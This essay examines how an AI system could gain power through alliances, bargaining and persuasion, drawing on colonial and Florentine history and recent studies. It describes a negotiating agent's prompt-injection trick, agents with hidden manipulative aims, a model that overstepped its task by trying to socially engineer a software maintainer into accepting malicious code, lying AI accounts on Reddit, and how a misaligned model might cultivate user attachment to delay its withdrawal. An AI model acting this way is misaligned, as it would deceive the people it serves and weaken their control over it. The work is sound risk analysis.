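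This history fits several premises of the argument that an AI could gain power through deals. The Company needed local people to act for it, some of whom profited personally, and each agreement paid for the next. Bengal's taxes later helped to pay for a mostly Indian army that the Company used to conquer other parts of India. A finance ministry that let an AI system run tax collection in return for a guaranteed income would be making a bargain like the emperor's.

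But the helpers' gains did not last. Mir Jafar lost his throne after little more than three years, and Mir Qasim had the two leading bankers killed in 1763. The deals also depended on force. Treachery decided the small battle of Plassey, but Buxar was a serious fight, and the emperor signed away the taxes only after losing it. If the Company had lost at Buxar, its earlier treaties would have been of very little use.

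### When the same methods failed

The East India Company had already fought the Mughals once and lost. In 1686, after disputes over customs duties and the treatment of its traders, it sent a small fleet and a few hundred soldiers to Bengal. The emperor Aurangzeb still controlled his governors and generals, so the Company had no powerful faction to ally with. Aurangzeb's forces drove the Company out of its posts in Bengal and besieged Bombay. In 1690 its envoys had to beg his pardon, and it paid a fine of 150,000 rupees.

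Aurangzeb then let the Company return because its trade was useful to him. That same year its men settled at the site that became Calcutta. After he died in 1707, his empire broke up into competing provinces, and by 1757 the Company could take advantage of divisions that had not been there in 1686. Expelling a newcomer may protect people only temporarily if they let it return and later become less united.

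Joseph-François Dupleix, who governed the French settlements in India, used local alliances before Clive did. In 1749 he backed a claimant to the throne of Hyderabad and another to the throne of the Carnatic, a region on the south-east coast. Both won at first, but the British backed a rival in the Carnatic, and Dupleix's candidate there lost and died in 1752. The French company's directors, who wanted trading profits, not expensive wars, recalled Dupleix in 1754.

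His failure supports the sceptics' view that rivals with advisers of their own can stop an outsider. But the winning prince fell deeply into debt to British lenders, and in 1801 the Company annexed his state, the Carnatic. Competition between the two outsiders had kept only one of them from dominating the region. Competition among AI systems might likewise keep any one of them from taking over a government but still leave officials unable to manage without AI.

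Japan expelled a foreign power that had gained influence through trade. Portuguese merchants arrived in 1543, when warlords were fighting for control of the country, and brought guns and Chinese silk. In 1580 one lord who wanted their trade gave the port of Nagasaki to the Jesuits, Catholic missionaries who had come with the merchants. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who was uniting Japan, took the port back a few years later. The Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who followed him, came to see Christianity as a threat to their rule, and they expelled the Portuguese in 1639 after a largely Christian rebellion. When a delegation from Portuguese Macau asked to resume trade, they executed most of its members.

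The shoguns could expel the Portuguese without losing access to silk because Dutch and Chinese merchants could supply it too. They kept the Dutch traders on a small artificial island at Nagasaki and controlled whom the traders met. Japan could therefore keep trading with foreigners without depending on any one group, although it achieved this through persecution that no modern government should copy.

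### A family that connected people who avoided one another

In all these cases the outsiders came from abroad. An AI adviser would work inside an organisation, where power can also come from a position between people who don't deal with one another directly. Padgett and Ansell (1993) show in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici* how the Medici family gained control of Florence this way.

John Padgett and Christopher Ansell reconstructed marriages, business partnerships and other ties among 92 leading families in early fifteenth-century Florence. The Medici, who were bankers, married into old patrician families, mostly from other parts of the city, but did business with newer families in their own neighbourhood. These two groups of supporters had few ties to each other, and the patricians looked down on the newcomers, so the groups could act together only through the Medici. The opposing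 families had many ties among themselves and several leaders, none of whom could command the rest.

In 1433 opponents of Florence's Medici family exiled its head, Cosimo de' Medici. A year later, when a government friendlier to him took office, his opponents called their armed supporters into the streets, but too few came and some of those soon went home. The Medici's supporters gathered quickly, and the government invited Cosimo back. He then dominated Florence for 30 years, mostly without holding high office.

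Padgett and Ansell call his behavior "robust action". He made moves that could serve several purposes at once, which left his options open and made it hard for others to tell what he wanted. They also argue that the network that gave him power grew out of earlier marriages and business deals, not from his own design. He seems to have understood its political value only as the crisis approached. A person or a system can therefore gain a powerful position without seeking it, and start to use it later.

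An AI system that served five departments that rarely spoke to one another would be in a similar position. It would know what each department wanted and could decide what to pass on. The departments could easily weaken its position by meeting without it, which would have been harder for the Florentine families because they disliked one another.

### Where the cases differ

| Case | Divided opponents? | Dependence on the newcomer | Force in reserve | Ability to expel the newcomer |
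|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés in Mexico | Yes | Low at first | About 1,000 Spaniards and many more allies | High in 1520, much lower later |
| Pizarro in Peru | Yes, after a civil war | Low, though rival princes wanted his support | 168 men, then reinforcements | A major revolt in 1536 failed |
| Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean | Yes, along the coasts | Low | A strong fleet | Low at some ports, high inland |
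| The Company in Bengal, 1757–65 | Yes, within the court | High, for soldiers | A small army that soon grew | Mir Qasim tried and failed |
| The Company against the Mughals, 1686–90 | No | Low | A small fleet | High |
| Dupleix in southern India | Yes | High among the princes he backed | A small army | A rival and his own employer stopped him |
| The Portuguese in Japan | Not by 1639 | Low once others could supply silk | Little on land | High |
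| The Medici in Florence | Yes | High, for contacts and credit | Armed supporters and an ally in Milan | Opponents succeeded in 1433, but only for a year |

Every newcomer that gained lasting power faced divided opponents. Dupleix did too but gained no lasting power, so division was not enough by itself. The two clearest failures, against Aurangzeb and in Japan, came when a single ruler controlled the country. This supports the sceptics' claim that people who unite can push an outsider back, but neither ruler relied on factions uniting voluntarily. Aurangzeb had inherited a strong state, and Japan's leaders had beaten their rivals in war.

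The Spaniards defeated the Aztecs and Incas even though neither depended on them for anything. Dependence mattered much more where the newcomer had less force of its own, as at first in Bengal and in Florence. An AI system that controls no weapons would be in the same position as these weaker newcomers, so organisations that keep their ability to work without it would remove one of its main sources of power.

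No case in the table is a pure example of gaining power through bargaining, because all the successful newcomers could call on armed men. The Medici came closest, but even they needed supporters in the streets in 1434. An AI might also get force from human allies who already had it. Without such allies, its agreements would last only as long as people chose to honour them, unless governments gave AI systems control of a large part of their armed forces.

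The East India Company's end is also relevant to AI developers. A large rebellion in 1857 failed to remove the Company, but the British Parliament, which had always been able to change or cancel its charter, took over its territories in 1858. The Company had by then governed Bengal for almost a century. Parliament's power over the Company did little for the people of Bengal, because Britain profited from the Company's rule and then replaced it with its own.

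### What such cases cannot settle

Eight cases chosen because they are interesting can't show how often an outsider succeeds. Suppose 100 outsiders tried to gain power through local alliances, and success came to nine of the 90 who faced divided opponents and one of the ten who didn't. The success rate would be one in ten whether or not opponents were divided. But someone who studied only the ten successes would find that nine had faced divided opponents, and could wrongly conclude that division helps.

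Kokotajlo made a modest attempt to test his idea. He predicted from the cases of Cortés and Pizarro that there would be a similar story from the same period, searched for one and found Albuquerque. But he was searching for successes, and when someone at his talk asked about conquistadors who had failed, he said that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died, often of starvation. He said there had probably been failed attempts on India as well. The successes are also not independent, because Pizarro knew what Cortés had done.

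The cases can still provide counterexamples to general claims, as Bengal does to the claim that a newcomer must be stronger than a whole society before it can come to rule it. The cases also suggest what to look for, such as a helper whose position depends on the newcomer, or an agreement that pays for the means to enforce the next one. They don't provide a basis for estimating the probability that an AI would succeed.

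An AI would have some advantages over these newcomers. It could talk to every faction at once, copy itself in minutes and learn a country's politics before its first conversation. Cortés needed interpreters and knew almost nothing about Mexico when he landed. Kokotajlo thinks greater intelligence might also give an AI the advantage that experience gave the conquistadors, but this is a guess, and nobody has measured how much intelligence helps in a conquest.

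Other differences would favour people. Developers can read an AI system's messages, retrain it and test how it behaves when it thinks it has won, though imperfectly. Aztec rulers could do none of this with Cortés. Developers can also switch the system off. And the Tlaxcalans had no earlier example of Spanish rule on the mainland to warn them, whereas government ministers today can read about how the East India Company went from trading in Bengal to collecting its taxes.

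## How well AI systems bargain

It is hard to test whether intelligence could do for an AI what experience did for the conquistadors. Researchers have run many tests of how well AI systems bargain over chairs, salaries and broken bicycles, which is much easier to measure.

### A competition between AI negotiators

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test, a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiating agents. Their 451 agents held 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, the agents bargained with one another over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job contract. The organisers scored each agent on how much it got, how much both sides gained together, how satisfied the other side was and how quickly the negotiation finished.

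The language model GPT-4.5 rated each agent's instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy, and for dominance, meaning firmness in pressing one's own case. Warm agents did better overall than cold ones, mainly because they reached more deals, although they earned fewer points when they reached one. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but more often failed to reach one. Many entrants had assumed that a ruthless agent would do best, according to Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

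Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating no matter how rude the other is. An AI that people depended on might therefore get good terms without being warm.

Some tactics worked only because the opponent was an AI. One of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection, which is putting an instruction in a message so that another AI system obeys it. The agent got its opponents to list the offers they might make. If they then proposed something worse, it asked, "How am I supposed to do that?", a question the negotiation writer Chris Voss recommends. Its opponents rated it in the bottom 12% for satisfaction. An AI that falls for this trick can't keep its fallback private, so it can't bluff about it.

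The agent that earned the most points in the contract negotiations worked through its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before making offers, and hid this reasoning from its opponents. They gave it the second-highest satisfaction rating of any agent.

These results come from single encounters between AI systems. AI also produced the satisfaction ratings, although they correlated fairly well with people's ratings. The competition took place in February 2025, and newer models are more capable than the ones it used and may be harder to trick.

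### Trading chips

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and purpose-built statistical agents in a trading game for three players. Each player starts with ten chips of every colour. Green chips are worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value of between 10 cents and $1 for each of the other colours. If one player values blue chips at 20 cents and another at 90 cents, both can gain by trading blue for green. Each player gets three turns to propose a trade. The 216 human players could earn their gains in real money.

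The statistical agents tracked how much the other players might value their own chips, ruled out values that didn't fit those players' answers, and proposed the trade with the largest expected gain. Groups of these agents achieved 74–80% of the highest possible total gain. In the three-colour version, groups of language models reached up to 62% and groups of people reached 59%.

People and the language model GPT-4o did about equally well in the study's bargaining game. GPT-4o made modest proposals that other copies of it usually accepted, while people made fairer-looking proposals that others rejected more often. Every group contained only one kind of player, so the game does not show who would win if people and GPT-4o played each other. An agent that concedes easily might do badly against someone who doesn't. Both of the study's main models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are long out of date.

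### People bargaining against AI

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment at the University of Osaka in March 2026, in which 78 people bargained either with one another or with GPT-5.4. Two players had to divide 100 points. The first player made an offer, the second could accept it or make a counter-offer, and the first could then make a final offer. At each new stage, the first player's points lost 40% of their value and the second player's lost 60%. If both players cared only about their own points, the second would accept an opening offer of 16, because making a counter-offer would earn no more than that.

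Some participants faced an AI whose points benefited nobody. Others played under a rule by which an AI's points could determine a participant's pay.

| Opponent | People's average opening offer | Share of unequal opening offers people accepted | People's average payoff when they went first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41.7 | 85.3% | 51.4 |
| AI whose points benefited nobody | 38.2 | 86.0% | 56.3 |
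| AI whose points could benefit a person | 38.3 | 97.6% | 55.7 |

People offered the AI less than they offered one another, and they did better against it when they went first. GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of exactly 40 in 253 of 260 games. People accepted unequal offers most readily when somebody else might benefit from the AI's points, so an AI seeking power would have a reason to bargain in the name of a person or a charity. Each group had only 26 people, though, so the experiment needs repeating.

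*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested an older model, GPT-5, against business students who had just taken a negotiation course. In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gains on average, and the students took 39.7%. The students then received extra coaching for a negotiation over a job, where the two sides could trade concessions on several issues. In 40 such negotiations, the students took 53.8% of the gains, but their lead over GPT-5 could be due to chance.

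Taking 60% of the surplus helps an AI, but the two sides' fallbacks can matter much more. In the earlier example with 100 units to divide, GPT-5's share of the surplus would raise the AI's total from 40 to about 44, whereas a fall in the people's fallback raised it to 55 without any special skill on the AI's part.

### Whether stronger models get better terms

In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested AI bargaining with its employees' own belongings. Sixty-nine employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and Claude agents then traded without asking for further approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

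All the agents in that market ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model. People with Opus agents completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average, and paid $2.45 less when buying. An item would therefore cost about $5 more if Opus sold it to Haiku than if Haiku sold it to Opus, a quarter of the average price of $20. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

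The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, and 11 of them preferred what Haiku had got them. However, only the deals from the all-Opus market were real, and people might eventually have noticed a bad deal if they had actually paid for it.

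Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. In September 2026 the company published a sequel, *Project Swap*, in which agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices. The company re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared language models with a theoretically rational bargainer in supply-chain negotiations. More capable models created more value and were better at avoiding deals that left them worse off than no deal. However, a model that creates more value does not necessarily win a larger share of it.

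AI agents often fail to use what they know when they bargain. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could work out what the other side wanted but did not reliably get better terms as a result. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. Making the agents say what they wanted in return for each concession did not make the agreements more efficient.

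Training can correct some of this. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a buyer agent that learned by trial and error and was rewarded based on the outcome. Against sellers instructed to insult and threaten it, the agent captured more than three times as much of the available gains as the most capable reasoning models in the comparison. A general-purpose model's weak bargaining is therefore poor evidence of how well a developer could make it bargain.

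Newer models have surpassed all the models named here, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5. The best systems can probably bargain better now, although a developer could also have trained them to be more generous.

### AI negotiators in business

Companies already use AI to negotiate. According to Fu and colleagues, Walmart uses chatbots to negotiate with suppliers, and the clothing retailer ASOS uses a bot to haggle with customers. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that AI agents are closing deals at such a scale that companies have to decide how much authority to give them.

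Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* talked an AI agent into giving away everything in its shop, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). A system this easy to persuade would have trouble keeping any power it gained.

A different problem with skilled agents is how hard they should press their advantage. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* that Anthropic has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

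### Skills that haggling does not test

To gain power through allies, an AI would have to choose whom to deal with, build a reputation, make its threats believable and plan over months. The experiments above provide much less evidence about these skills than about splitting a sum of money.

In most of these studies, the researchers decided who negotiated with whom. The agents in Project Deal found their own partners, and Opus's two extra deals suggest that it was better at finding partners or at closing a sale. But someone who wants ping-pong balls is easier to find than an official who would gain by granting an AI more access.

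*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2026 tournament that tested whether negotiators could get others to choose them. Simulated shippers and carriers negotiated freight prices with every possible partner at once, and an algorithm then paired them up, giving shippers the cheapest carrier it could. One program had trained only in one-to-one negotiations. Its rate of finding a partner fell from 62% to 16% when shippers were scarce and it had to compete for them. An AI with capable rivals might likewise bargain well and still lose the deal. The tournament also included nine fairly small language models, which lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two best specialised programs and won none. This is weak evidence about leading models, which are far more capable.

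Experiments have measured the impression an agent leaves more than how that impression affects later deals. Zhu and colleagues used AI judges to rate how often 13 models lied and what reputation their conduct would earn them. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to take slightly more of the gains, and models with better reputations took slightly less. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23% when it negotiated several issues and 50% when it negotiated only a price. In these tests, a model that lied did not have to regain the trust of someone it had cheated. Lying might hurt an AI's bargaining much more if it dealt with the same few officials for years.

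In the Osaka game, GPT-5.4 rejected 41 opening offers from people, and in 40 of those cases its counter-offer would have left it with less than it had just refused. Schelling's work on commitment suggests that a bargainer known for doing this could make believable threats to refuse. But people lowered their opening offers over the ten rounds, and GPT-5.4 could not use its earlier refusals to back up a threat because it remembered nothing from one round to the next. The buyer trained by trial and error faced threats but did not have to make believable ones.

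Planning over months is the hardest of these skills to judge from such short tests. GPT-5 and the students exchanged at most six rounds of messages, the Osaka sessions lasted about an hour, and Project Deal's market was open for a week. The transport ministry's system gained its power because good deals gave it more authority or access for later ones, but that did not happen in any of these tests. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest studying agents that remember earlier negotiations, because the advantage of warmth might grow as trust builds, or an agent might do best by starting warm and becoming more dominant later.

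## How far AI systems can sway people who make decisions

An AI system that bargains well still needs someone to agree, and people often agree because an adviser has changed their minds. Studies of this kind of influence have included far more people than bargaining experiments have, though the participants were mostly volunteers with little at stake.

### Elite debaters and professional fundraisers against AI

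Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared six AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group who chatted to an AI about a neutral topic.

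| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Four days' notice and 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 16 hours of paid preparation in all | 9.7 |
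| AI | Instructions to persuade with information | About 12.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, and they chose the issues. The best debaters could win up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for every human persuader in the first two experiments, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI's. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the human groups.

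Language models' clear lead over people is new. Linch cites a 2025 analysis that pooled seven earlier studies and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between the two. Newer models probably explain part of the change, but Hackenburg and colleagues also gave their models the strategy that had worked best in previous research.

### Why the AI won

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

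Coaching had done much less to close the gap. The debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their results improved by one point, which could easily be due to chance.

The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' suspicion that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

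Simon points out that people can inspect a persuader's reasons and reject them, but 37 claims in 14 minutes leave very little time to do so. An organisation could help its staff by limiting the length of an AI adviser's messages, but even the restricted AI argued as well as elite debaters who had prepared for two days. Having the AI speak might limit it more, because reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes, so an AI in a meeting would lose much of its speed advantage.

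### Getting people to act

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and a chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for that charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the comparison group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. Linch thinks the paper overstates this result, since people may give away pennies from a study bonus much more easily than their own savings.

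*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reviews two years of the institute's research, involving over 80,000 participants. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in one experiment with 14,779 British adults, a conversation of about ten minutes with an AI system raised the share who signed a real petition from about 21% to about 40%. Signing takes little effort, but it is a public act, and campaigners count signatures. AISI funded this work, and several of the researchers work there.

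Changing an opinion and prompting an action seem to require different methods. Hackenburg and colleagues note that conversations packed with information change opinions best but are less effective at prompting political action. To encourage donations, they told the AI to describe what a gift would achieve.

AISI also reports that models can infer hidden facts. If they became able to infer the worst terms an official would accept, that could help an AI more in a negotiation than eloquence would.

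Most of the persuasion had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

How much an AI's persuasion affects a decision depends on how soon people decide after talking to it. Suppose five board members rate a proposal at 40, 45, 48, 60 and 70, and vote yes if their rating is above 50. The proposal would fail 3–2. If each member talks to the AI, moves by the average amount and votes that afternoon, it passes unanimously. If they vote ten months after the conversation instead, it fails 3–2 again. A human canvasser could also have won the afternoon vote, by 4–1, so waiting would protect the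 board from human lobbyists as well.

### Experts who followed a coin toss

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who use AI agents still make the decisions that matter. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, the company's researchers Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption on 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. They asked the specialists to evaluate an advice programme run by a fictional farming cooperative and recommend either expanding or ending it.

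Each analyst worked with the coding agent Claude Code and had to make four choices, each with two defensible answers. For example, they could measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). A coin toss determined which answer the agent would favour for each choice, but the analysts did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly favoured the other answer, according to the German news site KIberblick (*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026).

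The analysts chose the agent's answer 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had ignored it. An 86% match is what we would expect if they followed the agent in 72% of cases and ignored it in the other 28%. Analysts who had already taken a side when the agent gave its view were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if it disagreed with them than if it agreed.

Another coin toss decided which final recommendation the agent would favour. Its arguments for that recommendation shifted the analysts' recommendations by 17 points, which could be chance in so small a study. But the agent's leans alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An adviser might therefore settle a decision more reliably by influencing what people measure than by arguing for the result it wants.

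More than half of the analysts later rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. A manager who questioned such an analyst would hear a sound argument and probably never learn that it came from the agent.

The analysts had good reason to defer to the agent. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. The analysts also finished in about 65 minutes with the agent, instead of 90. When two answers are both defensible, an expert loses nothing obvious by taking the agent's. But a misaligned agent could always favour whichever defensible answer suited its own goals, without making a false statement.

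Offices that use the same model would tend to be swayed in the same direction. If three departments each asked an analyst to make one such choice, all three analysts would pick the model's answer about 64% of the time at the rate in this study, compared with 12.5% if they ignored it. A minister could reasonably feel reassured that three experts agreed, even though their agreement may have come from the shared model.

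The researchers suggest that agents should present the best case for both answers, or ask for the user's view first. The second idea looks weaker because analysts who already had a view often dropped it when the agent disagreed. Long experience did not reliably prevent this. This is one study of 50 people working on a fictional problem, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 had started.

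### Advisers with a hidden aim

The agent in that study argued honestly, but *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) tested agents that had a reason to argue dishonestly. The 233 participants considered hypothetical problems about either purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional difficulties, such as criticism at work, each with one good option and three harmful ones. They rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with an agent built on GPT-4o.

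A neutral agent tried to help the participant. A second agent earned 100 points for steering the participant to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and none for the good one. A third agent had the same aim as the second and was also given a list of established psychological tactics. All three knew the participant's personality traits.

| Agent | Switched to a harmful purchase | Switched to a harmful way of coping |
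|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and psychological tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract puts the neutral agent's figure for purchases at 35.8%, which would make the gap smaller but still large.

The agent with the tactics did not cause more harmful switches than the agent with only a hidden aim. In the purchase problems, the tactics may have made the hidden aim easier to notice, since 29% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in the agent that had them, compared with 13% for the other agent. Most participants found the manipulative agents helpful. An official threshold for manipulation based on recognisable tricks could miss an adviser that recommended the wrong thing in a friendly way.

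These conditions favoured the agents. The products had no names, so participants couldn't look them up, and nobody lost money by choosing badly. Three of the four options were harmful, so even a participant who changed her mind at random would usually have ended up with a harmful one. That may be partly why so many people switched to a bad purchase after talking to the neutral agent. A purchasing manager who had to explain a bad contract to her director would have more reason and more ways to check.

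### Officials, judges, executives and legislators

None of these three studies tested officials, judges, executives or legislators on decisions within their own authority. The results could overstate the effect on such people, who usually have staff, opponents who point out errors, and a career to protect. In Hackenburg's study, knowledge of an issue protected participants only a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew a lot and 7.0 points among people who knew little.

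Existing relationships might matter more than knowledge. All the persuaders in that study were strangers to the people they tried to persuade, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. A minister may well believe her adviser of ten years over a fluent AI system. However, an AI system that has served her office for several years could become a trusted adviser too.

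An AI might also not need to persuade the minister. Ministers and chief executives rarely analyse data themselves. They read recommendations from people much like the 50 analysts, who adopted the agent's choices and rarely mentioned doing so. Even if the minister is very hard to persuade, an AI could have chosen how to measure the figure she bases her decision on.

AISI reports that in the summer of 2026, a model in one of its tests went beyond its instructions while trying to solve a cyber-security problem. It used social engineering (manipulating people to get access or information) to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept malicious code. A maintainer has real but narrow authority to decide what goes into software that many organisations may run. The model was trying to finish a task, not to gather power for later, but it still sought unauthorised access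 by trying to manipulate the person who could grant it.

People have also used AI to deceive decision makers. AISI cites reports that state-linked groups used it to build false identities and get hired as IT workers at Western companies, where a manager had to approve each hire. This is misuse by people, but it shows that AI-assisted deception can get past at least one ordinary check that companies rely on.

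### Why so little of this shows up outside the laboratory

Neither Tadepalli nor Linch, who worries about takeover through persuasion, has seen much sign yet of AI persuasion changing elections or public opinion. One might expect such changes if ten minutes with an AI can double the number of people who sign a petition.

The most obvious explanation is that the researchers had to pay for participants' attention. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that such long conversations are hard to reproduce outside the study, and that a message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness. Platforms also check who is using them, which limits whom an AI can talk to.

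Evidence from Reddit fits this explanation. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. According to Linch, these accounts changed people's minds more often than about 98% of real users did. When OpenAI had contractors rate the same model's written arguments against those of forum users, the model scored only around the 78th percentile. Although the Reddit experiment took place outside the laboratory, the AI already had people's attention because they had asked for arguments.

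Linch instead concludes from the same episode that experiments can understate what AI can do. The Reddit accounts lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. University ethics boards forbid most researchers to test such methods, but an AI trying to take power would not be bound by those rules. On this view, the gap might close suddenly once somebody used capable models without restraint.

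Competition could also explain the gap. Participants in the experiments heard only one side, while voters hear several. Opposing campaigns can use the same models, so their efforts might largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues add that an AI conversation may replace another attempt at persuasion that would have worked nearly as well.

How long the effect lasts also matters, because minds changed by a campaign in June must stay changed until November. Most of the effect on opinions had gone within ten months. Because some of it lasted, it seems less likely that participants were only telling researchers what they wanted to hear, since there would then have been little reason for any effect to last.

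These obstacles are smaller for an AI adviser inside an organisation. The adviser already has its user's attention and often has no rival in the conversation, and the user may sign something before the effect fades. If attention, competition and fading explain most of the gap, the laboratory results are a better guide to persuasion in an office than in an election. The 86% in the study of analysts is consistent with this, although that agent was choosing between defensible answers and not asking for anything an analyst would have been reluctant to give.

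Organisations could find out how far AI systems sway their own decision makers by repeating the coin toss in their work. A company could have its AI adviser favour one of two equally good suppliers at random for a few months, then count how often its buyers agreed. The company would need the buyers' consent, and knowing about the test might make them more careful than usual.

### Attachment and the return of GPT-4o

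A system can also influence a decision without arguing for it, if enough people become attached to the system. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes AISI studies in which people came to want more AI companionship over time while enjoying it less. Systems that sought a relationship to a moderate degree created the strongest attachment, so they would be more of a concern than systems that sought one intensely. Gausen is concerned about training methods that reward whatever people prefer in the short term.

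In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from its chatbot, ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some preferred the older model for their work, and others said they had lost a friend. Within days, the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

There is no sign that GPT-4o planned any of this. Training had made it warm and agreeable, and users who had grown fond of it put pressure on the company on their own. Their protests made removing the model more costly because subscribers could cancel, and no one had to change an executive's mind about which model was better. GPT-4o stayed in operation without needing to pursue that outcome, which instrumental convergence predicts a goal-directed system would seek.

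The users delayed GPT-4o's retirement by about six months, but the company gave up very little. It could still retrain the model or switch it off, and it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests. This supports the sceptics' view that such influence lasts only as long as people allow it to.

Six months could still matter if a developer suspected a hidden fault in a model and wanted to withdraw it. The developer might be unable to explain the danger convincingly, and users would be defending a system that had always been kind to them. A misaligned system that understood this would have a reason to win users' affection in advance. Its conversations would look much like those of a merely friendly system, so the developer would do better to decide beforehand how quickly it would withdraw a suspect model, and to tell users when they sign up.

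## How the risk is tested and rated

To decide beforehand when to withdraw a model, a developer needs a way to rate how dangerous it is. For influence over decision makers, the rating depends on whether the system can gain it, whether it tries to, and whether its setting would let it succeed. Suppose a ministry thinks its AI adviser has a 60% chance of being able to win over a senior official, a 5% chance of trying if it can, and a 30% chance of getting past the ministry's checks if it tries. The overall chance is 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.9%. If the chance of trying is really 50%, the overall chance is 9%.

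Researchers know most about ability, because they can measure it in trials with volunteers. Gausen argues that automated tests can't replace these trials. Software can spot an argument that looks persuasive, but the argument's effect depends on who reads it and what they already believe. The trials take time, though, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get far less time to study a model before its release. A developer in a hurry may have to rate a new model using results from an older one.

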